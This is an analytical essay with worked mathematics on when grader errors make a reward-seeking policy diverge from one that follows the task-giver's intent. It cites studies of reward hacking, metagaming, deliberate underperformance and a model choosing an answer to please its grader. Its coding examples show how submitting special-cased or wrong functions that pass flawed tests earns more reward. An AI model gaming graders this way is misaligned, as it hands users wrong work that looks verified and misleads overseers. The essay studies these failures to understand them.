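# How much grader error separates a policy that models its evaluators from one that follows their intent

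## The claim and the two policies it compares

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. AI companies use this method on language models after first training them on large amounts of text. The grader can be a person who compares answers, a second model that imitates such a person's ratings (a reward model), a language model working through a checklist, or a program that automatically marks each output right or wrong (a verifier). Developers use verifiers to teach skills like coding. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as running models through endless auto-graded tasks, many of which seem to have been malformed or impossible.

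Training updates the weights using only the score, so it has no access to anything else the person who set the task may have wanted. Nostalgebraist's *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), an essay by a pseudonymous writer on language models, points out that developers may dislike some route to a good grade, but the quantity that training maximizes does not include that dislike.

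Every output has two scores. The intended score, T, is how good the output is by the task-giver's intent, and the grader score, R, is the score it actually receives. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes the same distinction between "intended" and "implemented" reward, and works through an extreme case in which the model writes an answer and gives itself a grade between 0 and 1 that becomes its reward. If the model writes nonsense and grades it 1, it gets the maximum reward, though T is close to zero. A model that grades itself honestly gets less, because its answers are imperfect. In that setting, R carries no information about T. Most graders are much better than this, and the dispute is about those graders.

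### Two policies and one coding task

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The grader is three unit tests, each of which calls the function on a fixed input and compares the result with an expected value.

A policy is the rule by which a model chooses its outputs. An assistant with an intent-following policy picks the function it believes best does what the user wants. That function sorts the list and returns the middle number, or the average of the two middle numbers when the length is even. An assistant with an evaluator-model policy predicts how each possible function will do on the tests and submits the one with the highest predicted score. The two policies usually choose the same function.

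Now suppose all three test lists have an odd length. A function that always returns a single middle element passes, although it gives the wrong answer for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. This is a false positive, a wrong output that the grader accepts. The evaluator-model policy has no reason to choose either this function or the correct one over the other. Suppose instead that the author of the tests mistyped one expected value. The correct function now fails a test (a false negative), while a function with a special case for that input passes all three. The intent-following policy submits the correct function and loses marks, while the evaluator-model policy submits the one with the special case.

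The general statement needs one more term. Write $\hat{T}(x,y)$ for how good a policy expects output $y$ to be on task $x$. Write $b(x,y)$ for the predictable error, meaning the part of R minus T that the policy can foresee from the task and the output. Whatever else separates R from T is noise, which has an average of zero and drops out of the prediction. Then

$$\text{intent-following: } \arg\max_y \hat{T}(x,y) \qquad \text{evaluator-model: } \arg\max_y \left[\hat{T}(x,y) + b(x,y)\right]$$

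If $b$ is zero, or the same for every output, these are one and the same rule.

### The claim

In its strongest form, the claim is that we learn very little about how a model will behave from hearing that it "models the grader". If a grader is right 95% of the time, it marks 950 of 1,000 solutions correctly. A model that predicts every mark perfectly can tell good solutions from bad on the same 950, and is wrong only on the 50 that the grader got wrong. It could hardly predict the marks without knowing a lot about programming, since whether a test passes depends on what the code does. Most of what the model knows about its grader is therefore knowledge of the task.

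A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay applies a version of this to current coding agents. The commenter suggests that when the grading rubric is complex and the prompts resemble real use, a model has trouble guessing what specifically earns marks, and the easiest way to score well is to do reasonable things the user would want.

Some evidence suggests that a model can think more about its graders without behaving worse. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed OpenAI's o3 model through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They measured "metagaming", their word for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Metagaming rose on both capability and alignment tests, while the rate of successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very low. In one alignment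 test, the model answered a survey about power-seeking and then had to give a copy to a safety board. It increasingly reasoned about who might be checking, but its rate of misaligned actions ended about where it had started.

That rate was high throughout, though, so this result doesn't show that the behavior was harmless. In another test, which gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples between the end of that training and the deployed model, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The figures also count only the reasoning that a model writes down. They support the more modest half of the claim, that knowing a model reasons about its grader isn't enough to predict how it will act.

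The claim's arithmetic is correct. Its weak point is the 95%, which is an average over solutions that somebody else picked. A policy submits its own solutions, so if the 50 mistakes include a kind of output that it can reliably produce, the grader's accuracy on those submissions may be far from 95%.

The pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. Two graders might each be wrong 5% of the time, one because the machine running the tests crashes at random, and the other because it accepts any program that quits before the tests have run. The crashes contribute nothing to $b$ because no policy can foresee them, but any competent programmer can write a program that quits early. So the question is how large and how structured the errors must be before the two policies behave differently enough to matter.

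### Where the contrast comes from

The contrast grew out of an argument about AI takeover. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagined a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, with human feedback on a wide range of tasks. Alex knows that it is a model in training and knows a good deal about the people who rate it. Cotra argued that such training would push Alex toward "playing the training game", which means making its behavior look as desirable as possible to Magma's researchers while knowingly disregarding their intent wherever it conflicts with reward.

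Her reasons were all predictable errors, in the sense above. Raters who believe something false will mark down a model that tells them the truth. People like quick fixes that cause problems later, underweight rare disasters, and are slow to notice harms spread thinly over many people. A model that predicts these errors can get higher ratings by exploiting them than by following the raters' intent.

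Cotra also had an answer to the 95% argument, in effect. Honesty can at best tie with the training game, and it ties only if training contains no situation in which the model could see that deceit pays. A few such situations are enough to put the training game ahead. This doesn't contradict the claim as directly as it first seems to. The claim is about how much the conduct of the two policies differs, and Cotra's point is about which policy earns more reward. A small foreseeable error could leave their conduct nearly identical throughout training and still hand the higher score to the policy that exploits it. She granted that a model which only shaded its answers to please its raters wouldn't by itself be an existential threat. Her worry was about what the same strategy would do after deployment, when people no longer understood or controlled what the model was doing. (Whether training tends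 to produce such a strategy in the first place is a further dispute.)

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two things that Cotra's phrase had combined. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, the model might come to want the coins themselves, or it might come to want a good rating from the reward process and collect coins to get it. Carlsmith called a model that values the rating for its own sake a "reward-on-the-episode seeker". An episode is the stretch of behavior over which training directly pushes the model to do well.

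The most recent definition comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it has some internal picture of its grader and its beliefs about what earns a good score guide its behavior. An evaluator-model policy is at the far end of this scale. The degree can vary with context, so a model might think about graders on tasks that resemble its training and ignore them in ordinary chat. The definition is broader than Carlsmith's in two ways. It includes the graders of evaluations and the monitors of deployed models as well as the reward in training, and it applies whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

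*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the team's shorter write-up, gives an example. A user asks a late training checkpoint (a saved intermediate version of a model) for a random odd number. Stray metadata in the prompt shows a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should give an even number, and answers 4. The team picked this transcript for its clarity, so it shows that the behavior exists but not how common it is. To measure that, they ran controlled experiments in which they changed the model's beliefs about its grader.

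### Scoring well, exploiting a flaw, representing the grader

People often conflate three descriptions of a model: that it earns high reward, that it exploits a flaw in its grader, and that it represents its grader. A model can earn high reward without exploiting a flaw, and it can exploit a flaw without representing the grader.

A model that simply writes good code earns high reward from any decent set of tests. Højmark and colleagues state that this isn't reward-seeking, because a policy can consistently score well without any concept of reward.

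Researchers call exploiting a flaw reward hacking, and it doesn't require a concept of reward either. In the standard old example, an agent playing the boat race game CoastRunners learned to circle forever and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. It had no concept of a grader. Højmark and colleagues give the modern example of a coding model that has picked up the habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also counts rote habits, such as hardcoding the answer to a faulty test case, as reward hacking, and describes them as probably less dangerous than a motivation aimed at whatever training selects for.

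Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports figures from the security company Gray Swan on how often models exploit flaws, ranging from 0.8% for one current model to 62.8% for another. Rates like these count actions, so they can't show whether a model exploits flaws out of habit or by calculation.

One way to tell them apart is to change the evidence in front of the model and see whether its behavior changes. Nostalgebraist distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes", which persist whatever the context, from "flexible reward-pursuit", which adapts to it. For example, the median-writing assistant could be told that there are no tests today and that a colleague will read the code. If it still hardcodes answers, that looks like a reflex, but if it stops, it may have been tracking the grader. Nostalgebraist thinks most of the annoying behavior that users meet day to day is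 reflex, and cites the verbal tics that models keep up after a user has made clear they are unwelcome. Other researchers replied in the comments that the evidence for real adaptation to graders is already strong.

A model can also represent its grader without acting on that knowledge. It might work out exactly what the hidden tests check, notice the mistyped value, and still submit the correct function. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's term "metagaming" covers this model, but "reward-seeking" does not. A reward-seeker may also never exploit anything if all the tests it encounters are sound.

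### Whose intent

All of this assumes that there is a fact about what the evaluators want. The intent could belong to at least three parties: the rater who scores the work, the user who asked for it, or the developer who trains the model.

If the standard is the rater's own verdict, then T equals R by definition, the grader never errs, and the two policies are identical. The claim is then trivially true, so it has content only when T is based on something other than the score. Using the verdict as the standard also ignores cases like Cotra's rater with a false belief, who gives high marks to a comforting falsehood but would presumably want the truth if they knew they were mistaken.

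The choice of standard can greatly change the size of the error. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source Python projects, and unit tests grade the fixes a model writes for them (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of such projects to judge AI-written fixes. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 fixes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in maintainers' decisions.

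The same tests can look nearly perfect or rather poor depending on the goal. None of those fixes is an error if the only goal was to pass the tests, but about half of what the grader passed is a false positive if the goal was code that the project would accept. METR cautions that the agents dated from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025 and couldn't revise their work in response to comments, as a human contributor would. A maintainer can also reject code that works.

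Users and developers can also disagree, which is one reason Højmark and colleagues treat the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership as separate authorities in their experiments. The other reason is that a model that learns its grader rewards a certain coding style may conclude that users like the style too, and adopt it for their sake. It would then be following intent, using the grader's rewards as evidence of what users want.

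The natural standard is the intent of whoever gave the task. In ordinary use that is the user. In training it is usually the developer, who built the exercise to stand in for a future user's request. When a user asks for something the developer has ruled out, the same output can be right by one standard and wrong by the other, so "95% right" has no definite meaning unless we specify whose intent is the standard.

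## Which grader errors can change what a policy does

Once we settle whose intent counts, every output has a definite intended score, and we can split its grader score into three parts:

$$R(x,y) = T(x,y) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $b$ is the predictable error, as before, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. A policy has to commit to an output before it receives a grade, so it can compare only the grades it expects:

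$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid x,y] = T(x,y) + b(x,y)$$

The size of the noise doesn't change what an evaluator-model policy does. If a grader adds or subtracts 30 points on a coin flip, you can learn very little about an essay from a single grade, but the policy would submit the same essay as it would if there were no coin flip.

Whether an error counts as $b$ or as noise depends on whether the model can predict it. For example, a gap in a test suite is noise until the model works out what the tests check, which makes the error predictable.

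### Pass/fail graders

Verifiers are the simplest case. Let T be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and let R be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe such a grader by its false-positive rate (FP), the chance that a wrong output passes, and its false-negative rate (FN), the chance that a correct output fails. They assume that these rates depend only on whether the output is correct, and not on the kind of mistake or the phrasing.

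Now take an output that the policy thinks has probability $p$ of being correct. It can pass in two ways. It may be correct and escape a false negative, or it may be wrong and get a false positive. Adding the two gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,(1-\text{FN}) + (1-p)\,\text{FP} = \text{FP} + (1-\text{FP}-\text{FN})\,p = \text{FP} + J\,p$$

The quantity $J = 1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}$ is Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses it to summarize noisy verifiers. A perfect grader has a $J$ of 1. A grader with a $J$ of 0 passes wrong answers as often as right ones, and a grader with a negative $J$ passes wrong answers more often.

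The expected grade is linear in $p$ with slope J. If J is above 0, the output most likely to be correct is also the most likely to pass, so both policies choose it.

Suppose a grader has 30% false positives and 30% false negatives, so J is 0.4. An output that is 90% likely to be correct has an expected grade of 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66, one that is 50% likely to be correct has 0.50, and one that is 10% likely to be correct has 0.34. The errors shrink the gaps between the outputs to 40% of their true size but don't change the outputs' order, so they give the evaluator-model policy no reason to depart from the task-giver's intent.

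A grader can also have high accuracy but a J of 0. One that passes everything is right 95% of the time on a test set where 95% of the solutions are correct, yet a policy that predicts its grades has no reason to prefer a correct solution to a wrong one. Unlike J, accuracy depends on the proportion of correct solutions in the test set.

If J is negative, the two policies choose opposite outputs. With 60% false positives and 60% false negatives, J is −0.2, and the evaluator-model policy does best by submitting whatever it thinks is least likely to be correct. (The sign of J also governs whether training on such grades makes a model better or worse, as Rad and colleagues show.)

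### When the error rates depend on the output

All of this assumes that grader errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Cai and colleagues call their model a deliberately lightweight abstraction and point out that real verifiers violate this assumption. For example, an opening phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step" can lead a language-model judge to accept wrong answers.

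One of their stress tests simulated a math grader with a false-positive rate of 20% for every answer. Its false-negative rate was 5% for answers in the expected format and 45% for answers in riskier formats, such as a decimal. That gives a J of 0.75 for the first group and 0.35 for the second, both well above 0. But an answer that is 90% likely to be correct, written as a decimal, has an expected grade of 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.515. An answer that is only 50% likely to be correct, written in the expected format, has a higher expected grade of 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575.

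So the ranking is safe only if the rates are the same for all the outputs the policy is choosing between. A positive J isn't enough, either overall or within every category of output.

In this example, the policy can also write the better answer in the expected format, and this earns the highest expected grade, 0.875. A policy that is free to do this will end up giving the answer the task-giver wanted, in a format the grader can read. An error that depends on the output therefore harms correctness only when the policy has to give up some quality to benefit from it.

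### The condition for a different choice

Take two outputs, and let $y_1$ be the better one by the task-giver's intent. An intent-following policy picks $y_1$. An evaluator-model policy picks $y_2$ exactly when

$$b(y_2) - b(y_1) > T(y_1) - T(y_2)$$

In words, the choice flips when the worse output's advantage in predictable error is larger than its disadvantage in quality.

Several kinds of error can never satisfy this condition. The simplest is a constant added to the score of every output for one task. A grader might be generous on easy questions and harsh on hard ones, but on a hard question it takes the same amount off every possible answer, so the model can't avoid the penalty by answering differently. Cai and colleagues note that, equivalently, adding a constant that doesn't depend on the output leaves the expected training update unchanged.

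The pass/fail grader with fixed error rates is a less obvious case because its predictable error isn't constant. Outputs that are likely to be correct lose marks on average, and outputs that are likely to be wrong gain them. For two outputs with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of being correct, $b$ differs by $(1-J)(p_1-p_2)$. This is smaller than the difference in quality, $p_1-p_2$, as long as $J$ is above 0, so even a model that predicted these errors perfectly would gain nothing by using them.

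A bonus for some surface feature doesn't cancel out. Suppose a grader scores answers from 0 to 10, and the model can write a concise answer worth 8 or a padded one worth 7. If the grader adds half a point for length, the padded answer gets 7.5 and the concise one still wins. If it adds a point and a half, the padded answer gets 8.5 and wins.

A keyword bonus is usually less serious, because the model can add the keyword to its best answer and make it almost no worse. The two policies then produce the same answer apart from one word. A bonus for a confident tone is in between. It does no harm when the model knows the answer, but when the honest answer is "I'm not sure", the model can get the bonus only by misleading the user.

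The earlier example of the median-writing assistant shows how the condition works for pass/fail grades. When all the test lists have an odd length, the function that always returns a single middle element has a $T$ of 0 and an $R$ of 1, so its $b$ is 1. The correct function has a $b$ of 0. The two functions differ by 1 in both $b$ and $T$, so they tie. If the test writer mistyped an expected value, the correct function has a $b$ of −1 and the function with the special case has a $b$ of 1. The difference in $b$ is now 2, and the choice flips. The grade is reversed in this case, meaning that the grader rejects the correct output and accepts a wrong one that the policy can produce.

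A tie requires the assistant to be certain that its honest attempt will pass. Suppose the task is harder, and the assistant gives its best attempt a 70% chance of being correct but knows of a wrong function that is sure to pass. The difference in $b$ is still 1, but the difference in expected quality is only 0.7, so an evaluator-model policy submits the wrong function. If a model can produce a false positive at will, the two policies differ on any task where the model has real doubts about its own work, even if the grader marks every honest attempt perfectly.

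The condition also means that when the choice flips, the quality lost can't exceed the gap in $b$ that caused the flip. If the predictable error never varies by more than half a point between the outputs of a task, the evaluator-model policy's output is at most half a point worse than that of the policy that follows the task-giver's intent. This is the strongest argument that the two policies hardly differ, but it requires a limit on the error across every output the policy could produce, and a small average error doesn't guarantee one.

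*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the reward as a weighted mix of the probability that an output is acceptable, with weight $\alpha$, and a spurious component, with weight $1-\alpha$. The choice between two outputs flips when the spurious gap times $1-\alpha$ exceeds the true gap times $\alpha$. The paper also finds that the spurious component can dominate as optimization becomes more aggressive. In a small example in its appendix, training lowers the share of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive on the training data.

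### Why average agreement can mislead

A grader's accuracy or correlation is an average over a sample of outputs, but a policy that maximizes its predicted score submits only the output for which that prediction is highest.

Researchers study this with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, calculate that with 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half of the time. A flaw limited to that top 1% can therefore affect about half of the selected answers, even though it would barely change an average over all outputs. They also show that such a flaw has little effect until N is large enough for selection to reach it. If a flaw affects only the top 0.01% of scores, selecting from 100 candidates can lose at most 1% of the range between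 the worst and best quality.

Best-of-N differs slightly from an evaluator-model policy because it selects on the score each output actually received, including errors the model couldn't have foreseen. A policy that picks outputs by predicting their scores responds only to $b$, the part of the error it can foresee. The same mathematics applies to this policy if we treat the error in these results as $b$, which assumes the policy can foresee all of it.

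Whether the difference between the average and the top matters depends on how the errors are distributed. In the most favorable case, $T$ and $b$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the variance of $b$ is 10% of the variance of $T$. Measure quality in standard deviations from the average, so that $T$ has variance 1 and the predicted score $S = T + b$ has variance 1.1. The correlation between the predicted score and true quality is then

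$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.1}} \approx 0.95$$

Now let a policy choose the best of N outputs. Write $m_N$ for the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. A policy that chooses by $T$ gets an output of average quality $m_N$. A policy that chooses by $S$ gets an output whose predicted score averages $\sqrt{1.1}\,m_N$. For normal variables, the expected quality of an output with predicted score $S$ is $S/1.1$, so the chosen output has an average quality of

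$$\frac{\sqrt{1.1}\,m_N}{1.1} = \frac{m_N}{\sqrt{1.1}} \approx 0.95\,m_N$$

With 100 candidates, choosing by intent gives an output 2.51 standard deviations above average, and choosing by predicted grade gives one 2.39 above. The two policies will often choose different outputs of nearly equal quality, because the best few candidates are close together and a small error can reorder them. The ratio of the two gains doesn't depend on the number of candidates. Even if the predictable error varied as much as quality, the policy that chooses by predicted grade would keep 71% of the attainable gain.

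If real graders were like this, the claim would be close to right, because a policy that models its evaluators would do roughly what they want, but slightly less well.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The result depends on the normal distribution's thin tails, which make extreme values of $b$ extremely rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding some value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Wealth is heavy-tailed, for example, while height is not. If two people have a very large combined height, both are probably tall, but if they have a combined fortune of ten billion dollars, one of them is probably a billionaire and we learn almost nothing about the other.

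An output's predicted score is also a sum of two parts, its quality $T$ and an error $b$. When $b$ is heavy-tailed and $T$ is not, an extremely high score is almost certainly due to an extreme error, so it is almost no evidence of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this for outputs that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavy tail, the average quality of those outputs falls back to the average of all outputs as the threshold rises without limit. If the error is independent but light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, their average quality keeps rising with the threshold.

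Developers who train models with human feedback often subtract a penalty from the reward for straying from the original model, but this usual safeguard doesn't remove the problem. They measure the straying by KL divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed reward, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward with an arbitrarily small penalty. Such a policy behaves exactly like the original model almost all of the time, but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous score.

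Suppose the original model's chance of scoring above $t$ falls as $1/t^3$. A policy that scores above 1,000 on 1% of its outputs raises its average reward by at least about 10 points, with a divergence of roughly 0.15 from the original model. If it scores above a million, it needs to do so only once in 100,000 outputs to get the same 10 points, and the divergence drops to about 0.0003. The average quality of its outputs is about the same as the original model's. Kwa and colleagues caution that these are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training might not find them.

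Whether this happens doesn't depend on how strongly the grader's scores correlate with quality. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N with up to 512 candidates, limiting true quality to a fixed range. With normal errors, quality kept improving as N grew. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it leveled off above the average. With the heaviest-tailed errors they tried, quality rose and then fell at all six levels of correlation between score and quality. A higher correlation shifted the decline and made it milder but didn't remove it.

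*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a more favorable account of best-of-N. For sub-Weibull rewards, a class that includes some heavy tails but not the heaviest, it concludes that best-of-N avoids the severe failure that a KL penalty allows, because the winning score can grow only slowly with N. This slow growth rules out enormous scores at almost no divergence, but it doesn't guarantee that quality improves.

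Grader errors can make optimization harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines which form applies.

Gui and colleagues found that even normally distributed errors can cause harm if they are largest on bad outputs. The highest scores then go mostly to bad outputs whose scores were raised by error, and the selected answer can be worse than one chosen at random. In one of the failing simulations, the grader's rank accuracy was still 0.828. Kwa and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which the error averages zero at every level of quality but affects only outputs near the middle. Above a certain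 score, nearly all outputs are then of middling quality. Light-tailed errors therefore prevent this harm only if their size is also unrelated to quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models don't meet this condition.

The evidence on actual reward models is fairly reassuring about tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models and found roughly normal scores in most of their tests. An automated search for high-scoring nonsense found nothing extreme enough to cause the catastrophic case. Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on tasks with checkable answers and found that failures at the top were rare and occurred only in code generation. But those pools held 32 answers per prompt, and they stress that results from a finite pool can't establish what happens in larger ones. A policy that models its grader well may search much deeper than best-of-32.

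Pass/fail grades can't be heavy-tailed, because no output can score above 1. A verifier's errors are therefore never enormous, but as the coding example showed, an error of 1 is enough to change what an evaluator-model policy does if the policy can reliably produce the misgraded output.

Errors away from the top of the ranking often don't matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this is also true of training. A wrong score usually does no harm if it is below the average score the policy already earns, unless the output was the best one available. It also does little harm if the policy almost never produces the output. Standard ranking accuracy counts these mistakes as heavily as one that lifts a bad output above the best.

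### When a reward is hackable

So far the comparison has been between two rules for picking a single output. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), asked a more demanding question: could any improvement in the grader score ever make things worse? They call a pair of reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

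$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[T] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[T] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R]$$

That is, the grader strictly prefers one policy and the task-giver strictly prefers the other.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. If the robot gets one point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the reward is incomplete but not hackable, because a plan with more points never cleans fewer rooms. If it gets a point only for the attic, the reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more points than cleaning the other two rooms.

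Skalse and colleagues prove that a roughly correct reward is not usually safe when policies can act at random. Over the set of all such policies, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value.

Suppose a good answer, a fair answer and a bad answer have intended scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the grader gives them 1, 0.4 and 0. The grader ranks the answers correctly, so the policy that models the grader and the policy that follows intent both pick the good answer. But the grader misranks two other policies, one that always gives the fair answer and one that flips a coin between the good and bad answers. The first has the higher average intended score, 0.6 to 0.5, but the grader gives the second a higher average, 0.5 to 0.4. A grader can therefore be hackable even when the output it scores highest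 is the right one.

The pass/fail grader with fixed error rates meets this strict standard whenever J is above 0. Its expected score rises linearly with a policy's probability of being correct, so it ranks all policies, including random ones, as the task-giver would. Almost any error that depends on an output's style breaks this linear relationship, and the grader's ranking may then differ from the task-giver's.

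However, calling a reward hackable is a very weak claim. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they describe their definition of unhackability as arguably too strict, since it counts pairs of policies that no training run would ever encounter and differences in quality too small to matter. They also prove that imperfect but unhackable rewards always exist when the set of possible policies is finite.

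## How large the errors must be before behaviour differs

A policy that models its evaluators departs from the task-giver's intent more often when more tasks contain a grading error large enough to change its choice. For pass/fail grading, three numbers are enough to estimate roughly how often this happens.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration and don't come from any study. Suppose a coding assistant works through a large set of tasks, and its honest best attempt is correct on a share $s$ of them. The grader is sound on most tasks, but has two kinds of flaw:

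- On a share $f$ of tasks, the grader accepts the correct solution but also accepts a wrong one that the assistant can produce. This is a reachable false positive.
- On a share $g$ of tasks, the grade is reversed. The grader rejects the correct solution and accepts a wrong one that the assistant can produce.

Assume that the assistant knows where the flaws are, that honest mistakes always fail, and that flawed tasks are as hard as the others. On a task with a reachable false positive, the intent-following policy passes with probability $s$ and the evaluator-model policy always passes, so the second gains $1-s$. On a task with a reversed grade, the intent-following policy always fails and the evaluator-model policy always passes, so the gain is 1. On all other tasks the two policies do the same thing. The evaluator-model policy's average advantage in reward is therefore

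$$f(1-s) + g$$

Let $f$ be 5% and $g$ be 1%. If the assistant solves 70% of tasks honestly, the first term is 5% of 30%, or 1.5 points, and the total advantage is 2.5 points. The intent-following policy passes 69.3% of tasks and the evaluator-model policy passes 71.8%. The advantage falls to 1.25 points if the assistant solves 95% of tasks, and to its minimum of 1 point if it solves all of them.

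The first term shrinks because a false positive is useful only as a substitute for honest work that would have failed, and a better programmer has less of that. A reversed grade penalizes the correct solution itself, so becoming a better programmer doesn't help. In this example, reversed grades account for 40% of the advantage when the assistant solves 70% of tasks, and 80% of it when the assistant solves 95%. (This holds $f$ and $g$ fixed, although a more capable model may also find more flaws.)

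### How often the outputs differ

The share of tasks on which the policies visibly differ need not equal the advantage in reward. Where a false positive is available but honest work would also pass, the evaluator-model policy gets the same mark either way, so it has no reason to prefer one. If it submits the honest work in all these cases, it diverges on $f(1-s)+g$ of tasks, which is 2.5% when $s$ is 70%. If it always submits the false positive, it diverges on $f+g$, or 6%. An assistant that can tell when its own work is correct could be anywhere in this range, but one that can't has a reason to take the guaranteed pass, which puts it near 6%.

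The user loses a correct solution on only 0.7% of tasks at the lower end, where the assistant mostly replaces honest work that would have been wrong anyway, and on 4.2% at the upper end. But even at the lower end, wrong solutions that would have failed the tests now pass them, so the user is less likely to notice that they are wrong.

With these numbers, the two policies submit the same thing at least 94% of the time, which sounds like good news for the claim that they hardly differ. But it doesn't take many tasks to find a difference. If the policies diverge on a share $d$ of tasks, the chance of seeing at least one divergence among $n$ random tasks is $1-(1-d)^n$. For this to reach 95%, we need

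$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-d)}$$

That is 119 tasks at the lower rate of 2.5% and 49 at the upper rate of 6%. If the assistant solves 95% of tasks, the lower rate falls to 1.25% and the number of tasks rises to 239.

Reading the outputs is much faster than comparing pass rates because you look directly at the few tasks where the policies differ. To tell a pass rate of 69.3% from one of 71.8% at the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power, you would need roughly 5,200 tasks for each policy, if each gets its own random sample.

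However, this only works if the person or program checking the outputs can catch errors that the grader misses. Every divergent output in this example passed the grader, so rerunning the same tests would show nothing wrong. A checker that recognizes only half of the divergences needs 239 tasks at the lower rate instead of 119.

### Answer checkers and judges

Whether 5% and 1% are reasonable guesses depends on the grader. Cai and colleagues counted the errors two graders made on answers to the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark. The answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model trained for math. A rule-based checker, which extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer, rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

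*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, repeats these figures as 10.4% false negatives for the checker, and 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives for the judge. In the original paper, these are shares of all 500 answers. A false-positive rate is usually a share of the wrong answers only, so we can't put these percentages directly into Youden's $J$.

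They do set a limit on it. If $C$ of the 500 answers were correct, the judge's $J$ was

$$1 - \frac{168}{500-C} - \frac{81}{C}$$

and this can't be larger than about 0.04, whatever $C$ is. So on this sample, the judge's verdicts carried almost no information about which answers were right. This was one judge and one model, and some of the answers were very strange. In the false positive that Cai and colleagues print, the model miscopies the problem and then repeats an empty answer box over and over. But any model can write an empty box, so if a judge reliably accepts it, the false positive is a reachable one.

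The rule-based checker's errors are much less worrying. In one case, it rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was the equivalent fraction, 448/15625. A policy that knows this can write the fraction. If all 52 errors were of this kind, modeling the checker would add 10.4 points of reward without changing any of the mathematics. Such errors belong to neither $f$ nor $g$, so an evaluator-model policy can have a large advantage in reward and still do exactly what the task-giver wanted.

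The denominator also matters for other figures on rule-based checkers. Papers often cite about 38% as the share of correct answers that such checkers reject. Gupta and Joshi trace this figure to *TinyV*, by Xu and colleagues, which examined 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. Because that is a share of the rejections, a checker that rejects all of 200 wrong answers and 125 of 800 correct ones would produce the same 38.5%, although it rejects fewer than 16% of the correct answers. Huang and colleagues, also in the survey, measured acceptance directly and found that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct math answers on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

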